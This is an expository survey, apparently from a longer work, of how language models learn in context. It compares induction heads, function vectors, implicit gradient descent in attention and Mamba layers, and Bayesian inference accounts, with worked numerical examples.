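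Induction heads support some useful generalizations. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple equation combining batch size and context size predicts when the heads will form, regardless of model size. Whether the heads form depends strongly on how often and how reliably pairs of adjacent tokens recur in the training data.

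### Task vectors

Literal copying can't explain how a model answers the prompt about capitals, because "Canberra" doesn't appear in the prompt. In 2023 two groups found that a single vector inside the network can carry much of what the demonstrations contribute.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tried to separate working out the task from applying it. Their procedure would go as follows for the capitals prompt.

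1. Give the model the demonstrations, followed by a dummy query such as "Brazil ->".
2. At a chosen middle layer, save the vector at the final arrow. This is the task vector. Because the query was a dummy, the vector cannot contain the answer to the real question.
3. Start a new run with only "Australia ->" in the prompt, and replace the arrow's vector at the same layer with the saved one.

The second run has no demonstrations, so any information about the task must come from the patched vector. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this procedure kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompting, compared with 10–20% with no demonstrations and no vector. Hendel and colleagues also tested prompts whose demonstrations conflicted with the vector. In one case, the demonstrations picked the last item of each list, while the vector came from prompts that picked the first. The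 model gave the first item 78% of the time, so it mostly followed the vector rather than the demonstrations.

They tested only tasks with one-token answers and did not explain how the network builds the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads responsible. For each task $t$, they averaged the output of each head $h$ over many prompts that the model had answered correctly. Call this average $\bar a_h^{\,t}$. They then shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that the corrupted prompt $\tilde p$ no longer showed the task, and patched in the average from one head at a time. A head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

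$$s_h = P\left(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_h := \bar a_h^{\,t}\right) - P\left(y \mid \tilde p\right),$$

averaged over tasks and prompts. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the set $H$ of highest-scoring heads:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in H} \bar a_h^{\,t}.$$

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ten of the 448 heads were enough to build the vector. Todd and colleagues added it about a third of the way through the network when the prompt contained a query but no demonstrations. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. These figures count only queries that the model got right when it had ten demonstrations. The vector also worked in ordinary prose. When they added the antonym vector to the unfinished sentence "When I think of x, I usually", with a word in place of x, GPT-J produced that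 word's antonym 61% of the time, compared with 0% without the vector.

Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect. This suggests that the vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow and is not itself the answer.

### Which heads does few-shot learning depend on?

By this point, two accounts of in-context learning in the same kind of model each had causal evidence. Yin and Steinhardt compared them directly in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

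They gave every attention head two scores. For the induction score, they generated 50 random tokens, repeated them, and measured how much of its attention the head put on the token that induction would copy, averaged over 1,000 such sequences. They computed the function-vector score using Todd and colleagues' method. In each model, they treated the top 2% of heads on the induction score as induction heads and the top 2% on the function-vector score as function-vector heads.

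In seven of the 12 models, no head was both an induction head and a function-vector head. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. Function-vector heads also tended to be in slightly deeper layers. However, induction and function-vector scores were correlated. A typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of the heads in its model, and induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores.

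This correlation complicates ablation. If removing induction heads hurts performance, the cause may be that some of them also act as function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the ablations twice, each time disabling between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average. In the second round, which they call ablation with exclusion, they left the top 2% of function-vector heads active when disabling induction heads, and vice versa. They scored the heads on 26 tasks that they did not use to measure few-shot accuracy.

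In the first round, disabling either group reduced few-shot accuracy, though function-vector heads mattered more. With exclusion, disabling induction heads had little effect, and in models with more than a billion weights the effect was about the same as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two groups widened with model size. The groups had similar effects only in the smallest model.

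Disabling induction heads, however, reduced the token-loss difference more than disabling function-vector heads did in models with more than 345 million weights, although this gap narrowed as models got larger. In the smallest models, disabling either kind of head had little more effect than disabling random heads.

In most of these models, few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference depend on different heads, so they do not measure the same ability. This explains much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues, whose evidence for induction heads mainly concerned the token-loss difference.

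### Why the two measures come apart

Ordinary text is repetitive. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that a model could predict 31.7% of the tokens in their training data by finding an earlier copy of the same two-token sequence. Later tokens have more text before them to copy from, so a model that copies well will have a large token-loss difference. But many few-shot tasks, such as naming capitals or giving antonyms, require a word that isn't in the prompt.

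Şahin and colleagues tested this by training one model with a billion weights in the usual way and another, using a method they called Hapax, with no training signal at those repeated positions. The Hapax model was much worse at copying, and its token-loss difference got worse during training. But its average accuracy on 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying was 19.5%, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%. Anyone tracking only the token-loss difference would have wrongly concluded that in-context learning had failed to develop.

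They also computed the token-loss difference using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On these texts, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The well-known jump in in-context learning therefore seems to be mostly an improvement in copying.

A replication points to another reason. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the exclusion ablations on three models with an effective depth of 36 layers: a standard transformer, one that grew from four layers by duplicating them during training, and one that ran a single block of layers twice in every pass. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more.

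Kapl and colleagues then plotted the damage at each token position with 9% of the heads disabled. The damage from losing function-vector heads leveled off early in the text, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. Damage that is about equal at the 50th and 500th tokens cancels out of the token-loss difference, so this measure is bad at detecting what function-vector heads contribute to ordinary text prediction. In the standard model, these heads mattered more than induction heads for predicting late tokens, but the token-loss difference hid most of this effect.

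The replication also found that when researchers disabled larger shares of induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped transformers than in the standard one. The two mechanisms ranked in the same order in the new models, but their relative importance depended partly on how the network gained its depth.

### How separate are the two mechanisms?

Yin and Steinhardt's result depends on using scores to assign heads to mechanisms, and recent research gives some reason to doubt that the scores identify every relevant head. In an experiment on copying repeated random tokens, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that five heads that passed the usual behavioral test for induction accounted for only 60.8% of the benefit from repetition. A larger group of heads, identified from the weights alone, accounted for virtually all of it, even though most of the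 additional heads had almost no effect when tested individually. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found a head in the model OLMoE that never scored as an induction head but still contributed to induction. It attends from a token to that token's earlier occurrence, and disabling it lowered accuracy on an induction test by 3.2 percentage points.

Ablating a whole group of heads can also hide what its members do. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied heads that respond to the labels in demonstrations and found that some support the correct answer while others suppress it. In one Pythia model, removing the supporting heads weakened the correct answer, and removing the suppressing heads strengthened it by about as much. Removing both had almost no net effect, so it is risky to infer from a small ablation effect that the heads do nothing. However,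 Wang's models were weak at these two-choice tasks. This one got 54.6% right before any ablation, barely above chance, so the pattern may differ in models that have mastered a task.

A more basic difficulty is that the induction score measures exact copying of random tokens, while Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis also covered more abstract matching, which they had observed in some induction heads. Ablation with exclusion spares the heads most likely to do both, and defenders of the hypothesis could reply that these are the induction heads that matter. Yin and Steinhardt's results are strong evidence against the view that few-shot learning is mostly literal copying, but weaker evidence against the broader hypothesis.

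*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) gives this reply some support. It studies abstract patterns such as ABA, where the third item must repeat the first whatever the items are. Earlier research had reported that symbolic induction heads, which detect such patterns, largely overlap with function-vector heads. In Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, adding a function vector to prompts with no demonstrations raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%. With the symbolic induction heads disabled, accuracy with the vector was still 65%, and on the related pattern ABB it did not fall at all. The vector can apparently replace much of what those heads normally supply, as one would expect if the heads and the vector were parts of one process.

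Other induction heads change their behavior with the context. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes induction heads that learn from the context which earlier occurrence to rely on, with help from heads that track which part of a hidden structure the text is in. It found them in Qwen2.5 and in four more models from different developers, so they are not peculiar to one training run. According to *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), though, Pythia models spread induction over many heads in many layers, while Qwen2.5 models concentrate it in fewer. At this level of detail, the two families probably still share one mechanism, since heads in both do the same matching and copying.

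There is stronger evidence that a model can use different mechanisms within a single task. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a small transformer on sequences that switched back and forth between several number series, with a label marking which series was about to resume. The model needed the label to predict the first value after a switch. For later values, it could instead identify the series from the previous value. The circuits for the first and second values were completely distinct, and the model learned to continue a resumed series well before it learned to use the label. Daniels and colleagues found a similar gap between the first and second tokens of a translation in checkpoints of the language model OLMo. Tests with one-token answers, like those of Hendel and colleagues, cannot show how a model predicts the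 second token.

### Heads that change from one mechanism to the other

The two scores might be correlated because of how the heads develop during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight training checkpoints from each of their seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the strongest function-vector heads started as induction heads, with induction scores as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector heads that became induction heads.

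Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about why some heads seem to change from induction heads to function-vector heads during training. They favor the conjecture that induction is a stepping stone. The network learns this simpler mechanism first, and some heads later switch to a more effective one. The other conjecture is that these heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because they split their attention between the two. Yin and Steinhardt argue against this second conjecture because function-vector heads with low induction scores are still important for few-shot accuracy. They concede that the first doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, and suggest interfering with induction during training to see what happens.

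The Hapax experiment comes close to doing this. Only one head in the Hapax model ever attended strongly in the induction pattern, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model, and it developed that pattern gradually. Function-vector heads still developed, and few-shot performance still depended on them. The Hapax model began to learn tasks that require more than copying at about the same time as the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues excluded demonstrations with the same answer as the query, the Hapax model scored 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model.

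This is good evidence that the sudden formation of many strong induction heads is not a necessary stage. It doesn't show that a network could do without any induction, since some matching behavior remained. A stricter version of the training method, which also removed the training signal from near-repetitions, produced a model with only 10.9% average accuracy on the standard test. But that model got no training signal from more than half of its tokens, so its lower score may have little to do with induction.

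If heads often change roles during training, the fact that some move from induction to function vectors is weaker evidence of a special connection between the two. Xu followed induction heads through the training of three models with about a billion active weights each. Of all the heads that were either in the first group to pass the induction test or in the group that passed it at the end, only about a third were in both. Some early induction heads ended up attending mainly to the first token of the text and contributed nothing further to induction. Others took over finding earlier occurrences. Xu did not measure function-vector scores, so these results don't contradict Yin and Steinhardt's.

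Even a well-established connection between induction heads and function-vector heads would be only limited evidence that in-context learning is one kind of thing. Two of the small bones in the mammalian middle ear evolved from jaw bones, but findings about chewing don't predict how hearing works. A shared history matters here if it left similarities that affect performance, and it may have. Todd and colleagues found that function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations, much as induction heads would, so both might do worse if those answers were hard to locate. This is a reason to expect some shared failures in networks with attention heads, but not to expect the same response to every change in the prompt or the training data.

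## In-context learning as gradient descent on the prompt

Induction heads copy tokens, and function vectors encode which task later layers should perform. Small transformers can also learn to fit a new numerical rule to a handful of data points, which neither mechanism explains. In 2022 two research groups proposed that such networks run a standard learning algorithm within a single forward pass (one run from input to output), using the demonstrations as training data. Their main candidate was gradient descent, the method used to train most neural networks. It calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights a small step to lower the loss.

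The network's own weights stay fixed, so the algorithm adjusts a second, much smaller model that exists only implicitly, in the network's activations.

### One step of descent as one layer of attention

The simplest case is linear regression. Each demonstration pairs an input vector $x_i$ with a number $y_i$, and the small model predicts $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is its own list of weights. Its loss on the demonstrations is

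$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla L(w) = \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

If $w$ starts at zero, the gradient is $-\sum_i y_i x_i$. One step of size $\eta$ against the gradient gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$\hat y = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

An attention head computes something very similar. It scores each earlier key $k_i$ against the current vector $q$ and uses the scores to weight a value $v_i$ from each position. Ordinary transformers first pass the scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Linear attention skips this step, so its output is simply $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q)$. With $k_i = x_i$, $q = x$ and $v_i = \eta y_i$, this is the prediction above. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*,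 gave explicit network weights that produce this result. (They average over the demonstrations instead of summing, which only rescales $\eta$.)

The attention layer gets this answer without computing $w$. It compares the new input with each stored demonstration and adds up the labels, weighting each by how closely its demonstration matches. A recurrent network could get the same answer by keeping a running total of $y_i x_i$ and multiplying it by $x$ at the end.

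Later layers can take further gradient steps. After one step, the network replaces each label with its residual, which is the label minus the small model's prediction, and the next layer uses the residuals as its labels.

### Two demonstrations, several answers

Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 2), the new input is 3, and the step size is 0.2. The small model is a straight line through the origin with slope $w$. No such line fits both pairs, so any learning procedure has to trade off the error on one pair against the error on the other.

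*Batch gradient descent* uses both pairs at once. One step from zero gives $w = 0.2 \times (2 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 2) = 1.2$ and a prediction of 3.6. The order of the pairs doesn't matter because the step depends only on the sum of their contributions.

*Online gradient descent* takes a step after each pair:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - wx)\,x.$$

After (1, 2), the slope is 0.4, so the model's prediction for the next input, 2, is 0.8, which is 1.2 too low. The slope rises to $0.4 + 0.2 \times 1.2 \times 2 = 0.88$, and the prediction for 3 is 2.64. If the examples come in the reverse order, the slope rises to 0.8 and then 1.04, and the prediction for 3 is 3.12.

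*Ridge regression* minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, and it has an exact formula. With a penalty weight of 1, the slope is $\sum x_i y_i / (\sum x_i^2 + 1) = 6/6 = 1$ and the prediction is 3.0. This is also the best Bayesian estimate if the prior variance of the slope and the variance of the noise are both 1.

| Procedure | Prediction with (1, 2) first | Prediction with (2, 2) first |
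|---|---|---|
| One batch step | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Online descent | 2.64 | 3.12 |
| Ridge regression | 3.0 | 3.0 |

All of these procedures learn from context, but they make different predictions, and only online descent is sensitive to order. Two procedures may still agree on a single prompt. Ordinary least squares (ridge regression without the penalty) also predicts 3.6 here, because the step size happens to equal $1/\sum x_i^2$. With a third pair, (1, 1), one batch step would predict 4.2 and least squares would predict 3.5.

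### What trained toy models do

A construction shows that some setting of the weights carries out gradient descent, but not that training finds it. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single layer of linear attention on regression problems with ten demonstrations, ten-dimensional inputs and a new random rule in every prompt. The trained layer's predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step when they chose the best step size for that step. After they corrected for scale, its weights also matched those in the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. On test inputs larger than those in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way.

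The trained layer matches gradient descent very closely, but a single layer of linear attention can't compute much else. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved that one step of gradient descent is the optimal in-context learner for such a layer. This is a good explanation of why training arrives at this solution, but it depends on the limits of the architecture and may not extend to larger networks.

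Von Oswald and colleagues found that networks with several linear attention layers outperformed the same number of plain gradient descent steps. A modified algorithm that also transforms the inputs at each step, which they called GD++, described these networks much better than plain gradient descent did. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) studied a related form of descent that rescales the gradient before each step.

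In those experiments each token contained both an input and its label, unlike in ordinary text. When von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and labels in separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step, not two. Its first layer seemed to copy neighboring tokens together, much as a previous-token head does in the induction circuit, leaving only the second layer for the gradient step. The copying layer needed softmax, because training failed without it.

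In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) reached a more mixed conclusion. They proved that a transformer can take a gradient step on one example and can update a ridge regression solution one example at a time. They then trained ordinary softmax transformers on regression problems with eight-dimensional inputs and compared their predictions with those of standard algorithms. A single step of gradient descent was the best match only for one-layer models, and it did not match them well. Ridge regression best matched models with two to four layers, and ordinary least squares best matched those with eight or more. When they added noise to the labels, the best match was ridge regression with the penalty suited to the amount of noise.

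A match with least squares doesn't rule out gradient descent, since many small steps from zero lead to the same solution. To look for intermediate results, Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks to read quantities from the activations of a 16-layer model. These networks could recover $\sum_i y_i x_i$ by about layer 7 and the least-squares weights by about layer 12. This suggests that the model calculates the weights step by step, but it doesn't show which method the model uses, since both gradient descent and exact regression use $\sum_i y_i x_i$ to compute the weights.

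The attention pattern also affects whether the order of the demonstrations matters. In *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023) stacked many layers of von Oswald's construction and compared the usual one-way attention, in which tokens attend only to earlier ones, with full attention among the demonstrations. With full attention, the predictions approach least squares as layers are added. With one-way attention and the same weights, they approach the result of online descent with a step size of $1/\lVert x_i \rVert^2$, which is large enough to fit each new demonstration exactly and may undo the fit to earlier ones. In the worked example, full attention would give 3.6 in either order, while one-way attention would give 3.0 with (1, 2) first and 6.0 with (2, 2) first.

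### What Mamba learns

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, analyzed a single Mamba layer trained from random weights. They proved that, under certain assumptions, training leads to a particular update rule. Let $s_l$ be the part of the state that the output uses after $l$ demonstrations. The learned rule and the textbook rule for online descent are

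$$\text{Mamba: } s_l = \alpha s_{l-1} + (1-\alpha)\beta\,y_l x_l, \qquad \text{textbook: } w_l = w_{l-1} + \eta\,(y_l - w_{l-1} \cdot x_l)\,x_l,$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and $\alpha = 2^{-1/N}$ for a prompt with $N$ demonstrations.

The Mamba rule contains no prediction error. If the current weights already predict a demonstration correctly, the textbook rule changes nothing. Mamba's rule still shrinks the old state by the factor $\alpha$ and adds the new product $y_l x_l$. Jiang and colleagues rewrite it as

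$$s_l = s_{l-1} + (1-\alpha)(\beta\,y_l x_l - s_{l-1}),$$

which moves the state a fixed fraction of the way toward $\beta y_l x_l$. That is a genuine gradient step, but on the squared distance between the state and this target, and not on the squared error of the prediction. They accordingly call it a variant of online gradient descent. It works in their setting because the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, which makes the average of $y_l x_l$ equal to the true weights. With correlated inputs, that average would generally point in the wrong direction.

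After the last demonstration, Mamba's prediction is a weighted version of the sum $\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$ that a single batch step computes. The oldest demonstration has about half the weight of the newest. In this respect, the trained Mamba is closer to one batch step than to textbook online descent, even though it reads the demonstrations one at a time.

In the worked example, suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the Mamba state retains 0.9 of its old value and adds $0.2\,y_l x_l$. It predicts 3.48 with (1, 2) first and 3.36 with (2, 2) first, whereas textbook online descent gave 2.64 and 3.12. Putting (2, 2) first therefore lowers the Mamba prediction and raises the textbook one. The textbook rule's last update moves the slope toward the value that fits the final pair, and (2, 2) is fit by a lower slope than (1, 2). The Mamba rule gives the last product more weight, and (2,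 2) has the larger product. Someone who knew only that both systems do "online gradient descent" would probably expect the two predictions to move in the same direction.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the theory on a Mamba layer with four-dimensional inputs and 50 demonstrations per prompt. As the layer processed more demonstrations, the relevant part of its state aligned with the true weights, as predicted. But they fixed the decay rate before training, so the experiment shows that Mamba learns to accumulate products but doesn't test whether it learns that rate. Their analysis also covers only one layer, with nothing after it.

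Oh, Huang and Suzuki (2025), in *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning*, describe a Mamba layer as linear attention plus a nonlinear gate that controls how much each demonstration counts. In their model, the gate depends on the label and helps the network find which input direction matters for a nonlinear rule. Jiang and colleagues had made the gate independent of the input, so their result does not cover this ability.

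### Objections from pretrained language models

None of these networks learned from ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that researchers had conflated two claims. The weaker claim is that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. The stronger claim is that the weights that ordinary pretraining produces do this on any well-defined task. The toy models support only the weaker claim, because they were trained and tested on the same kind of regression problem.

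Shen and colleagues also doubt that the constructions resemble real models. For LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion weights, von Oswald's construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in some matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. I think sparsity alone is weak evidence because, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, only certain products of matrices have to match the construction, and many less sparse matrices have the same products.

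Their argument from order is more direct. Batch gradient descent gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but language models are sensitive to the order of demonstrations. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA eight news stories with topic labels in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more across orders than when they trained the model on the same examples, even with two optimizers that can depend on order. This is good evidence against equivalence with ordinary training, but weaker evidence against gradient descent on a small implicit model, since Ding and colleagues showed that one-way attention makes such a process sensitive to order.

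Shen and colleagues then compared LLaMA's ten most probable next tokens after prompting it with demonstrations and after training it on the same ones. These two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the demonstrations in different orders. Training was also much less efficient than prompting, reaching 42% accuracy on the news task with eight examples and 69% with 512. Updating only selected parts of the model gave similar results, but they could not search every possible part for an implicit model.

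Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reexamined evidence that in-context learning in a language model resembles fine-tuning, which is further training of the model's weights. Earlier work had found that demonstrations and fine-tuning shift the model's activations in similar directions. Deutch and colleagues found that untrained networks, which can't learn in context, scored about as well on this measure of similarity. On one sentiment task, the similarity was 0.05 for the trained model and 0.09 for an untrained one, where 1 is a perfect match.

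Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural reason to expect a mismatch. In a forward pass, the computation at each layer depends only on the layers before it. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer's weights also depends on the layers after it, because the gradient travels backward from the output. When they changed the training procedure so that each layer's update used no information from later layers, average similarity across six tasks rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still a poor match.

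Both papers are strong evidence against the idea that a prompt does what fine-tuning would. They don't rule out that some layers of a language model run a simpler learning procedure on a small model of the task.

### Context as an implicit change of weights

A later reply gives up the claim that the network actually runs gradient descent. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, start from the fact that each attention layer in a transformer feeds into an ordinary network layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output without the context and $a + \delta$ the output with it. The next layer then computes $W(a + \delta)$. It would get the same result without the context if its weights changed by

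$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{because} \qquad (W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W\delta.$$

For example, let $W$ be the single number 2, and suppose context raises the attention output from 3 to 4. The next layer then outputs 8. Without the context, it would also output 8 if $W$ were $8/3$.

The equivalence is exact, and Dherin and colleagues confirmed it to within a millionth in a ten-layer transformer. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends it to every position in the sequence and to later layers. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends it to newer transformer designs. It also holds if a recurrent or state-space layer replaces attention, so it might seem to be the common mechanism that a general theory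 of in-context learning needs.

But the result holds for any prompt, and even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The weight change is "implicit" in that no computer ever calculates it, and it differs from one query to the next, so the context doesn't correspond to one updated model. Adding the context one token at a time gives a series of weight changes that Dherin and colleagues write as gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of additive changes can be written this way with a suitably chosen loss. The result therefore has the problem described in Shapiro's dilemma, since it covers every realizer only by specifying very little about any of them.

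Some of their other results are more informative. For linear attention with suitable weights, the implicit change reduces to one step of batch gradient descent on the squared error, the procedure that gives 3.6 in the worked example. In a transformer trained on regression, the implicit changes pointed in nearly the same direction as fine-tuning updates on the same demonstrations. As the prompt got longer, the changes shrank toward zero with attention but stayed erratic with a standard recurrent layer. These results could have come out otherwise, but they concern toy regression models, so they don't answer Shen and colleagues' objection about models trained on text.

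### One mechanism or several?

"Implicit gradient descent" therefore names at least three claims. It can mean that activations carry out learning steps on a small model, that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the whole network, or that one can redescribe the effect of context as a change in weights. Evidence for the small-model claim is strong in some toy networks, but evidence for the fine-tuning claim in language models is poor. The redescription is true by algebra. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) extends the idea to prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and their scores. It relates the effect of these prompts to a reinforcement learning algorithm, but the correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions.

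Even the small-model claim covers several procedures. A single attention layer can take one batch step, a deep stack with one-way attention can approach online descent, and Mamba can keep a decaying total of products. All three count as gradient descent when described broadly, but they are different mechanisms for the purpose of predicting the effect of reordering the demonstrations.

Other findings would carry over more widely. In every procedure in the worked example, doubling all the labels doubles the prediction, because each procedure is linear in the labels. This holds whether the network stores the demonstrations or a running total. But it fails for the gated Mamba that Oh and colleagues studied, where doubling a label also changes how much its demonstration counts. The finding therefore generalizes across linear learning rules, a class that doesn't cover all in-context learning and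 isn't the same as gradient descent, since it also includes ridge regression.

Some in-context learning does not involve gradient descent on demonstrations. *HiPPO-Prophecy* (Arangath Joseph, Haefeli et al., 2024) constructs a state-space model that reads a changing signal, estimates how fast it is rising or falling, and uses this to predict the next value. The model works on signals it has never encountered, and its predictions improve as it reads more of them. Its update matrices are fixed, so unlike Jiang and colleagues' Mamba, it cannot multiply each label by its input. It could not solve the two-pair regression problem, and nothing in its calculation corresponds to a loss on the prompt.

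## In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Gradient descent is a procedure, so an account built on it leaves out networks that learn from context in other ways. A Bayesian account describes only the predictions and leaves open how a network arrives at them. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a language model completes a prompt as if it were inferring which task produced the demonstrations. For a prompt $D$ and a possible next token $y$,

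$$p(y \mid D) = \sum_\theta p(y \mid \theta, D)\,p(\theta \mid D), \qquad p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\,p(D \mid \theta).$$

Here $\theta$ ranges over the candidate tasks. The prior $p(\theta)$ is how common a task is in the training data, and the likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$ is how probable the prompt would be if that were the task. The posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$ combines the two. The model's prediction is the average of what each task would predict, weighted by the posterior, so the model doesn't have to select a single task.

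### Two tasks and two demonstrations

The pairs in the prompt about capitals fit "capital" and "largest city" equally well, so they don't change the odds between the two tasks. Suppose the demonstrations are instead "Turkey -> Istanbul" and "Brazil -> São Paulo", where neither city is the national capital. Suppose also that 80% of country-city lists in the training data are lists of capitals and 20% are lists of largest cities. When a country's capital is not its largest city, suppose the entry matches the list's task 90% of the time and is the other city 10% of the time.

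After both demonstrations, the weight of "largest city" is $0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.162$ and the weight of "capital" is $0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.008$. The posterior probability of "largest city" is its weight divided by the sum of the two, which is 0.95. For the query "Australia ->", the probability of "Sydney" is $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$.

| Demonstrations so far | Probability that the task is "largest city" | Probability of "Sydney" |
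|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Turkey | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Turkey and Brazil | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Each demonstration multiplies the odds in favor of "largest city" by nine, from 1:4 to 9:4 to 81:4. Each one therefore adds the same amount to the log odds, and their order makes no difference.

Real prompts, however, look unlike most training text. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a biography usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, whereas a prompt jumps from one person's nationality ("German") straight to another person's name ("Mahatma Gandhi"). They modeled documents as coming from a mixture of hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unobserved states and emit tokens. They proved that predictions become optimal as demonstrations accumulate, as long as each demonstration reveals more about the task than the unnatural joins between demonstrations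 obscure. They assumed that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly. Wies, Levine and Shashua removed that assumption in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) and gave guarantees for a finite number of demonstrations and a much wider class of mixtures.

Xie and colleagues also trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, on artificial documents generated from five such tasks. Both learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In one setting, a four-layer transformer reached 60% accuracy and an LSTM of about the same size reached 96%. The transformer failed on prompts from five tasks that were not in the training data. The formula implies this failure, because evidence cannot raise the posterior of a task whose prior is zero.

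### Why training favors this function

Suppose a certain context occurs many times in the training data, and the next token is "Sydney" 70% of the time and "Canberra" 30% of the time. A model that gives "Sydney" probability $q$ has an average loss of

$$-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q).$$

This is 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, 0.61 at $q = 0.7$ and 0.76 at $q = 0.9$, with the minimum at $q = 0.7$. The loss is therefore lowest when the predictions match the true frequencies. If the texts come from a mixture of tasks, those frequencies are the Bayesian average, because the posterior of a task is its share of the texts that begin this way.

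In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) give a general proof that applies to any architecture. They note that it doesn't show whether a particular architecture can represent or learn the optimal function. The proof also concerns the average over an unlimited supply of training text, so it only weakly constrains a model's predictions on prompts unlike anything in that text.

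They tested small networks on problems with a known posterior. In one, each sequence revealed a new one-to-one mapping among 20 symbols, pair by pair, and the best prediction for the next symbol spread probability evenly over the outputs not yet used. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such mappings and training used 100,000, so memorizing them would not have helped. The transformer's predictions were almost identical to the exact ones. Another problem required looking up one of 16 stored pairs. The optimal function was the same for all three architectures, but the transformer scored 100%, Mamba 97.8% and the LSTM 0.5%, about chance.

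### A rival to the circuits, or a description of what they compute?

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, and why, from the procedure it uses and from the physical parts that carry it out. Two cash registers can both add even though one works in decimal and the other in binary, so we can know what a register computes without knowing which procedure it uses.

The Bayesian account is about what in-context learners compute, whereas induction heads, function vectors and gradient steps are proposals about how they compute it. The account conflicts with a proposal only when the proposed procedure can't produce Bayesian predictions. In the two-pair regression example, ridge regression gives the Bayesian estimate, and a network could compute that estimate with an exact formula or through a series of small corrections. But the result of online gradient descent depends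 on the order of the examples, so a network that runs it is not an exact Bayesian predictor for data whose order carries no information.

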